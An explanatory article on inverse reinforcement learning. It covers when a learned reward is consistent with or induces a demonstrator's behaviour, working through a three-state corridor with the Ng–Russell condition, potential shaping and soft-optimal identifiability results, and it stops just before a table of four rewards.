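# When a learned reward is consistent with demonstrated behaviour

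## What it means for a reward to explain behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a rule that assigns numbers to situations or actions, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, the behaviour is given, usually as recordings of a person, an animal or a machine (the demonstrator, or "expert" in most papers), and the task is to find a reward function that accounts for it.

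No single test is settled for whether a reward explains some behaviour. One natural test is whether the recorded behaviour is optimal under the reward. A reward that scores every outcome equally passes this test because it makes all behaviour equally good, yet it explains nothing. Stricter tests exist, and it is easy to switch from one test to another without noticing.

Control theorists studied this problem before it had its current name. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, started from a control law, a fixed rule that turns the measured state of a machine into a steering signal, and set out to "find all performance indices for which this control law is optimal". A performance index is the control engineer's counterpart of a reward function. He asked for all the indices because he expected more than one. Kalman solved the problem for linear systems with constant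 coefficients, a single control variable and quadratic losses. His main theorem tests the control law alone. It shows that a stable law is optimal for some index of this kind exactly when its "return difference", the difference between a signal injected into the feedback loop and the signal that returns, has absolute value at least one at every frequency. Casti (1980), in *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory*, later derived conditions under which two criteria yield the same optimal law when the dynamics stay fixed, so that observing the optimal controller cannot distinguish between them.

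Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, brought the question into machine learning. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, stated it formally for Markov decision processes, the standard model of sequential choice. They characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal and found that there are many, which they called degeneracy. They then proposed heuristics for choosing a reward that separates the observed policy as far as possible from worse ones.

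### Why anyone wants the reward

Someone who only needs the behaviour could skip the reward and fit a mapping from situations to actions directly. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) note that the crudest version of this, replaying an expert's trajectory, fails in highway driving because the traffic differs each time. They add that reinforcement learning rests on the presupposition that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Arora and Doshi similarly argue that a reward can be transferred to another agent, including one whose environment has some additional states. A table of copied actions has no entry for a state the demonstrator never reached, but a planner can use the reward to compute an action there, and an observer can use it to predict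 what the demonstrator would do.

Some people want the reward for its own sake. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), who introduced a Bayesian form of IRL, mention preference elicitation, where the goal is to learn what somebody values. Biologists have used IRL to study animal behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it matters a great deal whether the inferred preferences are the demonstrator's real ones if the aim is to understand the demonstrator, but hardly matters if the aim is imitation, so long as the preferences help produce the right behaviour.

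### A corridor with three states

A small example helps define the terms. A corridor has three states: Start, Road and Goal. In Start and Road, the agent can "stay" or "go". Going always moves it from Start to Road, or from Road to Goal. In Goal, its only action is "remain". Rewards depend only on the agent's current state, so any reward can be written as three numbers, in the order Start, Road, Goal. The true reward is (0, 0, 1). The demonstrator begins at Start and always chooses "go" until it reaches Goal.

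A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities τ(s′ | s, a) for the next state s′ after action a in state s, a starting point, a reward function R and a discount factor γ. The discount factor lies between 0 and 1 and multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Here γ = 0.9, so a reward one step away counts for nine tenths of the same reward now. In the inverse problem, R is unknown and everything else is usually known.

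A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The demonstrator's policy has π(go | Start) = π(go | Road) = 1. Running a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, and the return of a trajectory is its discounted total reward:

G = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

The expected return of a policy from the starting point, written J(π), is the average of G over the trajectories the policy produces. An optimal policy maximises J(π).

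The value function Vπ(s) is the expected return from state s under policy π. It satisfies the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state is the current reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. In the corridor, we can solve this backwards from Goal. At Goal, V = 1 + 0.9V, so V(Goal) = 10. Road gives no reward and leads to Goal, so V(Road) = 0.9 × 10 = 9. Start gives no reward and leads to Road, so V(Start) = 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. This is also the demonstrator's expected return J.

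To judge a single action, let the agent take it once and follow the policy afterwards. The expected return of doing so is

Qπ(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · (expected Vπ of the next state),

and the advantage is the difference it makes, Aπ(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s). A negative advantage means the action is worse than following the policy. One "stay" at Start delays everything by a step and yields 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, a loss of 0.81.

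The occupancy measure is the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state-action pair:

dπ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The demonstrator is at Start only at time 0, which has weight 1, and at Road only at time 1, which has weight 0.9. It reaches Goal at time 2 and stays there, so the weights for Goal are 0.81 + 0.729 + …, which add up to 8.1.

| State | True reward | Value of always going | Return from one "stay", then going | Advantage of "stay" | Occupancy of the demonstrator's action |
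|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 8.1 | 7.29 | −0.81 | 1 |
| Road | 0 | 9 | 8.1 | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| Goal | 1 | 10 | no such action | no such action | 8.1 |

The occupancy measure is useful because it splits the return into a part that depends only on behaviour and a part that depends only on reward: J(π) is the sum of dπ(s, a) · R(s, a) over all pairs (s, a). The demonstrator's return in the corridor can therefore be calculated without simulation, and is x + 0.9y + 8.1z for any candidate reward (x, y, z).

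Abbeel and Ng's imitation method relies on the same linearity. They described rewards as weighted sums of features, such as whether the car is in the middle lane, and searched for a policy whose discounted feature totals come within ε of the expert's. Such a policy earns within ε of the expert's return under every reward whose weights are suitably bounded, including the unknown true reward. As Abbeel and Ng note, the method can do this without recovering the true reward. Successful imitation is therefore weak evidence that the reward used to produce it was correct.

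Skalse and Abate use a more general reward, R(s, a, s′), which may also depend on the next state. Within one environment the extra argument adds nothing, because averaging over next states gives an R(s, a) with the same returns. If the transition probabilities change, the two rewards can give different returns.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose an algorithm proposes a reward for the corridor, and someone says this reward explains the demonstrator's behaviour. This could mean that always going is an optimal policy under the reward, that it is the only optimal policy, or that a stated theory of how the demonstrator chooses predicts always going when applied to the reward.

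A reward is consistent with the demonstrated policy when no policy has a higher expected return under it, that is, when J(demonstrator) = max J(π). Other policies may tie. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) uses this equation to define the feasible reward set, which is the set of all such rewards. The set contains the true reward (0, 0, 1) and also (0, 0, 0), under which every policy is optimal. A less trivial member is (0, 1, 1), which gives 1 at Road as well as at Goal. Under it the demonstrator earns 0.9 + 8.1 = 9, and an agent that walks to Road and stays there forever earns 0.9 × 10 = 9. Always going is therefore optimal, but this reward gives it no advantage over staying at Road.

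Multiplying a reward by a positive constant does not change how it ranks policies, so every consistent reward belongs to an infinite family of consistent rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) defines the feasible set using the demonstrator's occupancy measure, and fixes the scale by requiring rewards to be non-negative and sum to one over all state-action pairs. This gives "suboptimal by 0.1" a definite meaning. It also excludes the all-zero reward, but not the equally uninformative reward that assigns the same small value to every action in every state.

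A strictly consistent reward makes the demonstrated behaviour the only optimal behaviour from the start state. Of the rewards above, only (0, 0, 1) qualifies, because "stay" has a negative advantage in both states where it is available, as the table shows. According to a lemma in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the same pattern of signs is sufficient for a unique optimal policy in tasks of fixed length.

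The remaining claim is about how a reward produces behaviour. Skalse and Abate define a behavioural model as a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. A reward induces a policy under a given model if the model returns that policy for that reward. Perfect optimality can be a behavioural model only with a rule for breaking ties, because a function must return one answer. If a coin flip decides between equally good actions, the reward (0, 1, 1) yields an agent that leaves Start at once but then acts at random at Road, so it does not induce the demonstrator's policy.

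Most other models add noise. Boltzmann rationality makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β · Q(s, a)), where Q is the action's value under optimal play afterwards and β sets how sharply the agent favours better actions. Under the true reward, the value of "go" at Start is 0.81 higher than that of "stay", so with β = 1 the agent chooses "go" with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.81), about 69%. At Road the probability is about 71%. The true reward is strictly consistent with always going but does not induce that behaviour under this model. No reward does, because a Boltzmann-rational agent gives every action some probability. At β = 10 both probabilities exceed 99.9%, which is close enough to 100% for most purposes.

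A reward can also induce a policy without making it optimal. If a second demonstrator goes with exactly those probabilities, 69% and 71%, the reward (0, 0, 1) induces their policy under the Boltzmann model with β = 1. But the policy earns only about 7.45, and the maximum is 8.1, so the reward is not consistent with it. A claim that a reward "explains the data" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a behavioural model.

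This matters when comparing results. Lazzati and colleagues observe that methods built on different assumptions are designed to find different reward functions, even when given the same expert's policy. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) separately describes the rewards that explain behaviour under each of three models: exact optimality, Boltzmann rationality, and the soft-optimal model, in which the agent maximises return plus a bonus for randomness. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) also includes the environment's transition probabilities in the behavioural model, since the same reward would produce different behaviour in a different corridor.

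### Policies and the trajectories that reveal them

All three definitions refer to a policy, which specifies behaviour in every state, but recordings cover only the states the demonstrator happened to visit. Ng and Russell gave two algorithms for a fully known policy and a third for the more realistic case of a finite set of trajectories.

The always-going demonstrator is convenient because one run passes through the whole corridor. If a demonstrator stays at Start for ever, no recording of any length shows what it would do at Road. Suppose the reward is (1, 0, 0.5). Staying at Start earns 10, while leaving at once earns at most 1 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 5.05, so staying is right. Now suppose the policy also has "stay" at Road. That is a mistake, because staying there is worth 0 and going on to Goal is worth 4.5, but it does not reduce J because the agent never reaches Road. Skalse and Abate reserve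 the word "optimal" for policies that choose well in every state, and note that a policy can maximise J without being optimal in this sense. Lazzati and colleagues need only J to define their feasible set, and remark that earlier definitions presuppose the expert's policy at every state and action. The definition through J is the one that recordings can be used to check.

Recordings are also finite. Abbeel and Ng cut trajectories off after a fixed number of steps and bound the resulting error. With γ = 0.9 and rewards no larger than 1, a 44-step recording determines the return to within 0.1, because all later rewards together add less than that. Randomness is harder to deal with. The always-going demonstrator goes straight from Start to Goal every time, but the noisy demonstrator, with probabilities of 69% and 71%, produces the same run about 49% of the time. Ten such runs in a row would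 be good evidence against the noisy policy, which would produce them with a probability of less than one in a thousand, but not against a demonstrator who goes 99.9% of the time.

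## Testing whether the demonstrated policy is optimal for a reward

If the observer knows the demonstrator's policy π and the transition probabilities exactly, rather than only from finite recordings, whether a reward is consistent with π is a yes-or-no question. The definition, J(π) = max J, compares the demonstrator with every other policy. The Bellman equation reduces this to one inequality for each action the demonstrator does not take. In an environment with 20 states and two actions in each, a deterministic demonstrator can be checked with 20 inequalities, although there are more than a million deterministic policies.

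### The Ng–Russell condition

Start with rewards that depend only on the state, and write R as a column of numbers, one per state. Let P_π be the matrix whose row s lists the probabilities of the next state when the agent follows π from s, and let P_a be the same matrix for an agent that takes action a. The Bellman equation for the demonstrator's values is

V = R + γP_πV, so V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R.

The inverse of I − γP_π exists because γ is less than 1, and it equals I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …. Its entry in row s and column s′ is therefore the expected discounted number of visits to s′ by a demonstrator who starts from s.

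Now let the agent take action a once and follow π afterwards. This is worth R + γP_aV. The policy is optimal in every state exactly when no such one-step deviation pays, that is, when R + γP_πV ≥ R + γP_aV in every row. The agent collects R(s) whatever it does in s, so R cancels. Dividing by γ and substituting for V gives

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

Ng and Russell gave this characterisation in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Oh derives it in the same way.

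Checking one-step deviations is enough, even though a rival policy could deviate at every step. Suppose no one-step deviation from π increases its value V in any state. Then V ≥ R + γP_π′V for any other policy π′, because π′ only averages over actions that bring no improvement. Substituting this inequality into its own right-hand side repeatedly gives V ≥ R + γP_π′R + γ²P_π′²R + …, where the right-hand side is the value of π′. So no policy does better than π from any state. Conversely, if a deviation does increase the value in some state, a policy that makes it on every visit to that state and otherwise follows π does better than π from there.

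### Which rewards pass in the corridor

For the always-going demonstrator, with states in the order Start, Road, Goal, the rows of (I − γP_π)⁻¹ are (1, 0.9, 8.1), (0, 1, 9) and (0, 0, 10). The first row repeats the occupancies from the earlier table. The only alternative action is "stay". P_π − P_stay has the rows (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1) for Start and Road, and a row of zeros for Goal, where there is nothing to choose. Multiplying the matrices leaves two non-trivial rows, (−1, 0.1, 0.9) and (0, −1, 1). A state reward is therefore consistent with always going exactly when

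r_Goal ≥ r_Road and r_Start ≤ 0.1·r_Road + 0.9·r_Goal.

The first inequality means that an agent at Road loses nothing by moving on. The second compares staying at Start forever with leaving. An agent that leaves spends a tenth of its remaining discounted time at Road and nine tenths at Goal, and these fractions are the weights.

| Reward (Start, Road, Goal) | r_Goal − r_Road | 0.1·r_Road + 0.9·r_Goal − r_Start | Result |
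|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0.9 | consistent, strictly |
| (−2, −1, 0) | 1 | 1.9 | consistent, strictly |
| (−1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | consistent, with a tie at Road |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | consistent, with ties everywhere |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | consistent, with ties everywhere |
| (0, −1, 0) | 1 | −0.1 | rejected |

The demonstrator's walk is optimal for the first three rewards, although they give the agent quite different incentives. The reward (0, 0, 1) favours being at Goal, (−2, −1, 0) penalises the agent until it gets there, and (−1, 0, 0) penalises only being at Start. The walk is not optimal for (0, −1, 0), because that reward penalises crossing Road and gives nothing for reaching Goal, so an agent would do better to stay at Start.

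Multiplying each middle column by −0.9 gives the advantage of one "stay" at Road or at Start. For the rejected reward, the advantage at Start is 0.09. This is small for a single step, but an agent that stays forever gains it at every step, for a total of 0.9.

### Advantages, and a formula that generates every consistent reward

R cancelled only because the reward was the same for all actions. When the reward r(s, a) also depends on the action, it stays in the comparison, and the natural quantity to use is the advantage. *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) studies the whole class of rewards compatible with a demonstrator's behaviour. It starts from a two-part version of the Ng–Russell result, which requires the advantage to be zero for every action the demonstrator takes with positive probability and at most zero for every action it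 never takes.

This form also covers stochastic demonstrators. In each state, the advantages of the actions taken, weighted by their probabilities, average to zero. If none of them is positive, none can be negative either, so a demonstrator who mixes two actions in a state must be indifferent between them. Metelli and colleagues' remark on their lemma, that π is the only optimal policy if the second inequality is strict, therefore holds only when π is deterministic. A demonstrator who mixes two actions of zero advantage could change their probabilities and still be optimal.

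Metelli and colleagues then turned the test into a formula. Let V be any list of numbers, one per state, and let ζ(s, a) ≥ 0 be any list of losses, one per state-action pair. A reward is consistent with π exactly when some choice of V and ζ gives

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ·E[V(s′)] − ζ(s, a)·1{π(a | s) = 0},

where the last factor is 1 for actions the demonstrator never takes and 0 for the others. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, restate the formula in operator notation with the same signs. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* has the counterpart for tasks of fixed length, but its lemma prints a plus sign before the expected value of the next state. The first line of its proof implies a minus, and the minus is correct.

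If π is optimal, then Q(s, a) equals V(s) for the actions π takes and V(s) − ζ(s, a) for the rest, where ζ(s, a) ≥ 0 is the loss from taking action a. Since Q(s, a) is also r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)], rearranging gives r(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] − ζ(s, a), with ζ = 0 for the actions π takes. Conversely, suppose r is defined by this formula, using any V and any nonnegative ζ that is zero for the actions π takes. For those actions, the formula is the Bellman equation, so V is the demonstrator's value function. The other actions have advantage −ζ(s, a), which is never positive, so π is optimal for r.

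Metelli and colleagues observe that the ζ term depends on the expert's policy but not on the environment, while the reverse holds for the V term. In the corridor, setting V = (8.1, 9, 10), with losses of 0.81 and 0.9 for staying at Start and Road, recovers the true reward. Setting V to zero and both losses to 1 instead gives a reward of −1 for staying at Start or Road and 0 for everything else. Always going is the only optimal behaviour under this reward too, even though it gives Goal no special status.

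The formula also gives a quick test here for state rewards, which assign "stay" and "go" the same reward. For these, the loss from staying equals 0.9 times the rise in V from one state to the next. Losses cannot be negative, so a state reward is consistent with the demonstration exactly when the demonstrator's value never falls along the corridor. The reward (0, −1, 0) fails because the demonstrator's value falls from −0.9 at Start to −1 at Road, before rising to 0 in the last state.

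### A certificate from linear programming

The third form of the test works with occupancy measures. Not every list of non-negative numbers d(s, a) is the occupancy measure of some policy. The discounted time spent in a state has to match the discounted rate of arrival:

Σₐ d(s, a) = μ(s) + γ·Σ τ(s | s′, a′)·d(s′, a′),

where μ(s) is the probability of beginning in s and the sum on the right runs over all pairs (s′, a′). The solutions form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Return is linear in d, so finding an optimal policy means maximising a linear function over this solid, which is a linear program.

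Every linear program has a companion, its dual. Here the companion looks for numbers v(s) that make Σ μ(s)v(s) as small as possible while satisfying

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ·E[v(s′)] for every state and action.

Any v that meets these constraints gives an upper limit on the return of any policy. Multiplying each constraint by d(s, a) and summing gives Σ d(s, a)r(s, a) ≤ Σ μ(s)v(s), because the arrival equation cancels all the other v terms. By the duality theorem, the smallest such Σ μ(s)v(s) equals the largest return.

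*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* defines the feasible set as the rewards for which some v satisfies the constraints and makes the duality gap zero. The duality gap is the difference between Σ μ(s)v(s) and the demonstrator's return. Such a v is a certificate, because anyone can confirm that the demonstrator is optimal by checking the inequalities, without planning. For the true reward in the corridor, v = (8.1, 9, 10) satisfies the constraints, and v(Start) = 8.1 equals the demonstrator's return. For the reward (0, −1, 0), the demonstrator's return is −0.9, but no v can close the gap because the constraint for staying at Start, v(Start) ≥ 0.9·v(Start), requires v(Start) to be at least 0.

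The sum in the argument above is also related to the advantages. When the gap is zero, the slack in the constraints, weighted by the demonstrator's occupancy, sums to zero. Since slack is never negative, it must be zero at every state-action pair the demonstrator visits.

A maximum over a polytope always occurs at a corner, and the corners come from deterministic policies. The corridor has three corners for paths beginning at Start. The times spent in each state are (1, 0.9, 8.1) for always going, (10, 0, 0) for staying at Start, and (1, 9, 0) for walking to Road and stopping there. Requiring the first policy to earn at least as much as each of the others produces the same two inequalities as the matrix calculation.

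The set they define is a cone, so it contains every positive multiple of a consistent reward and the sum of any two. In the three-dimensional space of state rewards, this cone is a wedge between two planes that meet along the line of constant rewards (c, c, c). If you draw the three numbers independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, the resulting reward has about a 32% chance of being consistent with always going.

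#### Where the forms part company

The matrix condition and the advantage test check the demonstrator's policy at every state, while the linear program, like the definition through J, checks only how well the demonstrator does from where it starts. The results differ for the earlier demonstrator who stays at Start forever and would also stay at Road. The advantage test rejects the reward (1, 0, 0.5) because staying at Road is a mistake. The linear program accepts it, with v = (10, 4.5, 5) as certificate, because it uses the value of acting optimally from Road, which is 4.5, rather than the demonstrator's own value there, which is 0.

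Similarly, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that even infinitely many recordings of an optimal demonstrator leave the reward almost unconstrained in states the demonstrator never visits. The only requirement is that the reward in those states must not make it better to leave the visited ones. For the demonstrator who stays at Start, this means r_Start must be at least as large as both r_Road and 0.1·r_Road + 0.9·r_Goal. Road and Goal can otherwise have any rewards, including large negative ones.

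#### Objectives that are not sums of rewards

All three forms assume that the demonstrator maximises a linear function of its occupancy measure. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek, 2024) examines demonstrators who maximise a concave function instead, which covers some kinds of caution and limited attention. In its example, a tired ship's captain chooses among ports worth 10, 5 and 1, with waters worth −100 close to the direct route. The captain knows that mistakes are likely and heads for the second-best port by a path that leaves room for error. Nothing in the environment is random, so under the standard objective only the direct route to the best port is optimal, and the test rejects the captain's true reward.

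The arithmetic is correct, and the captain's route is suboptimal in the standard sense, but it would be a mistake to conclude that these are not the captain's preferences. Çelikok and colleagues propose a replacement test in which the reward may depend on the occupancy measure. The test fixes the reward at the demonstrator's own occupancy, then checks whether any other policy would earn more. Because the reward is fixed, this check is again an ordinary linear program.

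### What the feasible set always contains

The zero reward makes every policy optimal, so the feasible set is never empty and finding a member of it is trivial. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* warns that a solver given only the constraints may return a degenerate reward of this kind, depending on the objective or how it breaks ties. Practical methods therefore add a rule for selecting a reward.

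Constant rewards pass for nearly the same reason. A reward of c at every step adds c/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy, or 10c in the corridor, so the ranking doesn't change. This holds only if the reward continues forever. Many environments have an end state after which the agent collects nothing, so a constant reward per step encourages it to delay reaching the end if the reward is positive, or to hurry if it is negative. If Goal were such a state, a reward of 1 per step until the end would be (1, 1, 0) in the corridor, which fails the first inequality. The reward (−1, −1, 0), a constant penalty per step, passes strictly.

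Potential shaping is the least obvious member of the list. Choose any function Φ of the state, the potential, and replace the reward with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along a trajectory, the shaping terms cancel in pairs. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on, until only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot influence where it starts, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount. As Skalse and colleagues recount, Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment. Skalse and colleagues add that shaping lowers both Q(s, a) and V(s) by Φ(s) and leaves every advantage unchanged.

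A potential can make a reward look very different. If we apply a potential Φ equal to the demonstrator's own values, (8.1, 9, 10), to the true reward in the corridor, "Go" earns 0 at both Start and Road. "Stay" earns 7.29 − 8.1 = −0.81 at Start and 8.1 − 9 = −0.9 at Road. Remaining at Goal earns 1 + 9 − 10 = 0. The new reward no longer rewards reaching Goal. It only penalizes staying at Start or Road, by an amount equal to the advantage of "Stay" in that state under the true reward. The two rewards seem to describe different agents, but they rank all policies from Start identically.

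The formula with V and ζ accounts for this. Changing V while holding ζ fixed is potential shaping, and changing ζ alters how bad the untaken actions are. Optimal behaviour does not determine V or ζ and only shows that the losses are not negative.

### How much the optimal policies determine

The zero reward is consistent with both always going and never moving, so rewards can't be sorted into separate groups by the behaviour they are consistent with. This makes it hard to say exactly how much optimal behaviour reveals. Skalse and colleagues remove the difficulty by assuming that the demonstrator takes every optimal action with positive probability, so any action it never takes is strictly worse than those it does take. They also assume that the demonstrator's policy depends only on the set of optimal actions in each state. Otherwise, a demonstrator with two equally good actions could, in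 principle, encode the whole reward function in the decimal digits of the probability with which it picks one of them.

Under these assumptions their theorem is exact. An optimal policy determines the reward up to optimality-preserving transformations and no further. A reward R₂ is such a transformation of R₁ when there is a function Ψ of the state with

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s) for every s and a,

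and equality holds exactly for the actions that are optimal under R₁. Ψ plays the part of the value function for the new reward. The condition is the advantage test again, now with strict inequality for every suboptimal action. Skalse and colleagues show that complete knowledge of all the optimal policies would reveal no more than this.

In the corridor, the theorem places the true reward strictly inside the wedge. Every reward there is an optimality-preserving transformation of every other, while (−1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0) are excluded because they make staying at Start or Road optimal. This set is still much larger than shaping and rescaling would produce. Staying at Start loses 0.9 times as much return as staying at Road under (0, 0, 1), but 1.9 times as much under (−2, −1, 0). Shaping leaves advantages unchanged and rescaling multiplies them all by the same factor, so no combination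 of the two turns one reward into the other. A demonstrator who never errs gives no evidence about this ratio, but one whose errors depend on how much return they lose would.

The assumption that all optimal actions appear in the demonstrations is demanding, because real demonstrators have habits and may always take the left of two equally good paths. Skalse and colleagues argue that violating it does little damage if the reward is only used to compute a policy. The learner would wrongly infer that the right-hand path is worse, but it would not learn a reward under which a bad action becomes optimal. That is a fair defence for control in the same environment, but it does not help someone who wants to know what the demonstrator cares about, since the learner has inferred a preference that does not exist. Without the assumption, the learner never wrongly excludes the true reward, but the zero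 reward is again allowed, and every policy is optimal for it.

### Rewards on states, actions or transitions

The size of the feasible set also depends on which variables the reward function can take as inputs. Skalse and colleagues use R(s, a, s′), the most general of the usual forms, and treat the others as restrictions of it. A restriction can only remove candidate rewards from the set.

With transition rewards, the corridor has five state-action pairs and three conceivable next states for each, so a reward consists of 15 numbers. Ten of these belong to transitions that cannot happen, such as jumping from Start straight to Goal, and they can take any value without affecting behaviour. When an action has random outcomes, the reward for one outcome can also rise if the reward for another falls, provided that the average is unchanged. Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution. If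 "go" at Road failed one time in five and left the agent where it was, adding 1 to the reward for each success and subtracting 4 for each failure would average to zero. Every policy's expected return and every action's value would stay the same, so even exact knowledge of the action values would not reveal the change.

Rewards on state-action pairs remove this freedom, but they do not necessarily rule out potential shaping. When transitions are deterministic, the state and action determine the next state, so a reward on state-action pairs can include the shaping term from any potential. The corridor's five numbers correspond to three freely chosen values in V and two non-negative losses.

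Requiring the reward to depend on the state alone allows much less shaping. At Start, the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) differs between "stay" and "go" unless Φ is the same at Start and Road. The same argument at Road shows that Φ must also have this value at Goal. The potential must therefore be a constant k, which only subtracts 0.1k from every reward. This rules out the reward that penalises standing still, although it is a shaped copy of the true reward.

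The apparent gain comes entirely from an assumption. Skalse and colleagues point out that restricting the reward's form amounts to assuming that the true reward does not depend on the arguments left out, which may or may not be warranted. Suppose the demonstrator in the corridor does not care about Goal and only dislikes standing still. An observer who considers only state rewards still finds the wedge, which is full of rewards that pass the test strictly, including (0, 0, 1). The true reward is not in the wedge, but the observer cannot tell this from the behaviour, because always going is optimal both for the true reward and for the rewards in the wedge.

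## Rewards that induce a noisy demonstrator's policy exactly

Suppose the demonstrator in the corridor chooses "go" nine times out of ten at both Start and Road, and otherwise stays a step longer. Most people would say that this demonstrator wants to reach Goal and is sometimes slow. But the tests for exact optimality exclude every reward that favours Goal. Because the demonstrator mixes the two actions, the tests require staying to be as good as going in both states, and only constant state rewards make this true.

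Real demonstrators vary their actions, but an exactly optimal agent typically uses one action in each state, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021). A small change in the reward usually leaves the optimal agent's behaviour unchanged, but occasionally switches an action completely. Researchers therefore often include the demonstrator's variation in the behavioural model and ask which rewards induce the same probability for each action.

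### Two models of noisy choice

A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses according to the advantages A* of the optimal policy:

π(a | s) = exp(β·A*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β·A*(s, b)).

This is the earlier definition with advantages in place of Q-values, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The agent ignores its own future mistakes.

A soft-optimal agent takes its own randomness into account. It maximises the expected discounted sum of r(s, a) + λH(π(· | s)), where H(p) = −Σ p log p is the entropy of its choice. Entropy is zero when the choice is certain and largest when all actions are equally likely. The weight λ sets how much the agent gains from being random. The best policy satisfies

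Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)],
V(s) = λ log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/λ),
π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ).

Here Q and V are the "soft" versions of the usual functions, because V is a smoothed maximum that approaches the largest Q as λ shrinks to zero. The weight λ corresponds to 1/β in the Boltzmann model. Many papers call this policy the maximum causal entropy policy.

The two models give different predictions for the same reward. Under the true reward with β = λ = 1, the soft-optimal agent goes 60% of the time at Start and 61% at Road, compared with the 69% and 71% calculated earlier for the Boltzmann-rational agent. The soft-optimal agent goes less often because it gets an entropy bonus only where it has a choice of actions, and Goal has only one action.

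In both models each reward yields exactly one policy, so the zero reward no longer explains every policy. It makes all advantages zero, so a Boltzmann-rational agent acts uniformly at random. A soft-optimal agent does the same if every state has the same number of actions. In the corridor, again because of Goal, a soft-optimal agent with zero reward goes only 26% of the time at Start and 16% at Road. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the familiar example of a constant reward rationalising any behaviour has misled people into thinking that rewards can never be identified. Under maximum entropy, a constant reward rationalises only one policy.

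### All the rewards behind one policy

Cao and colleagues worked out exactly which rewards induce a given soft-optimal policy. Set λ = 1 and let π give every action a positive probability. Then r induces π exactly when

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + ν(s) − γE[ν(s′)]

for some function ν that assigns a number to each state. Any ν will do, and ν turns out to be the soft value function of the resulting reward.

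One half of the proof assumes that r induces π. Then log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s), and rearranging gives the formula with ν = V.

For the other half, choose any ν and define r by the formula. Then r(s, a) + γE[ν(s′)] equals log π(a | s) + ν(s). The exponentials sum to exp(ν(s)) over the actions because the probabilities sum to one, so ν solves the equation for V. To show that this solution is unique, let V be any solution and let g = V − ν. Substituting both into the equation shows that exp(g(s)) is an average of terms exp(γE[g(s′)]). Where g takes its smallest value m, every term is at least exp(γm), so m ≥ γm. Since γ < 1, m cannot be negative. The same argument at the largest value shows that g cannot be positive. Therefore V = ν, and the policy formula returns π.

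Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, a reward has nk numbers and the policy has n(k − 1) independent ones, which leaves n free. In the corridor, the reward has five numbers and the policy has two independent ones. The remaining three are the values of ν.

Two rewards from the formula differ only by potential shaping. This agrees with a theorem of Skalse and colleagues, which covers rewards that may also depend on the next state. They show that a Boltzmann-rational or soft-optimal policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. Exact optimality also leaves the losses ζ free, so a noisy demonstrator reveals more about the reward than a perfect one. Because a noisy demonstrator eventually tries every action, unlimited recordings reveal its policy in every reachable state. Skalse and colleagues find that having recordings instead of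 the policy itself adds ambiguity only about transitions that can never be reached.

The two models have the same kind of ambiguity but lead to different rewards. For the demonstrator who goes nine times out of ten, no reward in the corridor induces the policy under both models with β = λ = 1. The reward's scale also depends on the λ the observer assumes. For a general λ the first term becomes λ log π(a | s), so an observer who doubles λ can double the whole reward and predict the same behaviour.

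### Four rewards for one demonstrator

The table applies the formula to the demonstrator who goes with probability 0.9. All four rewards induce this policy exactly.

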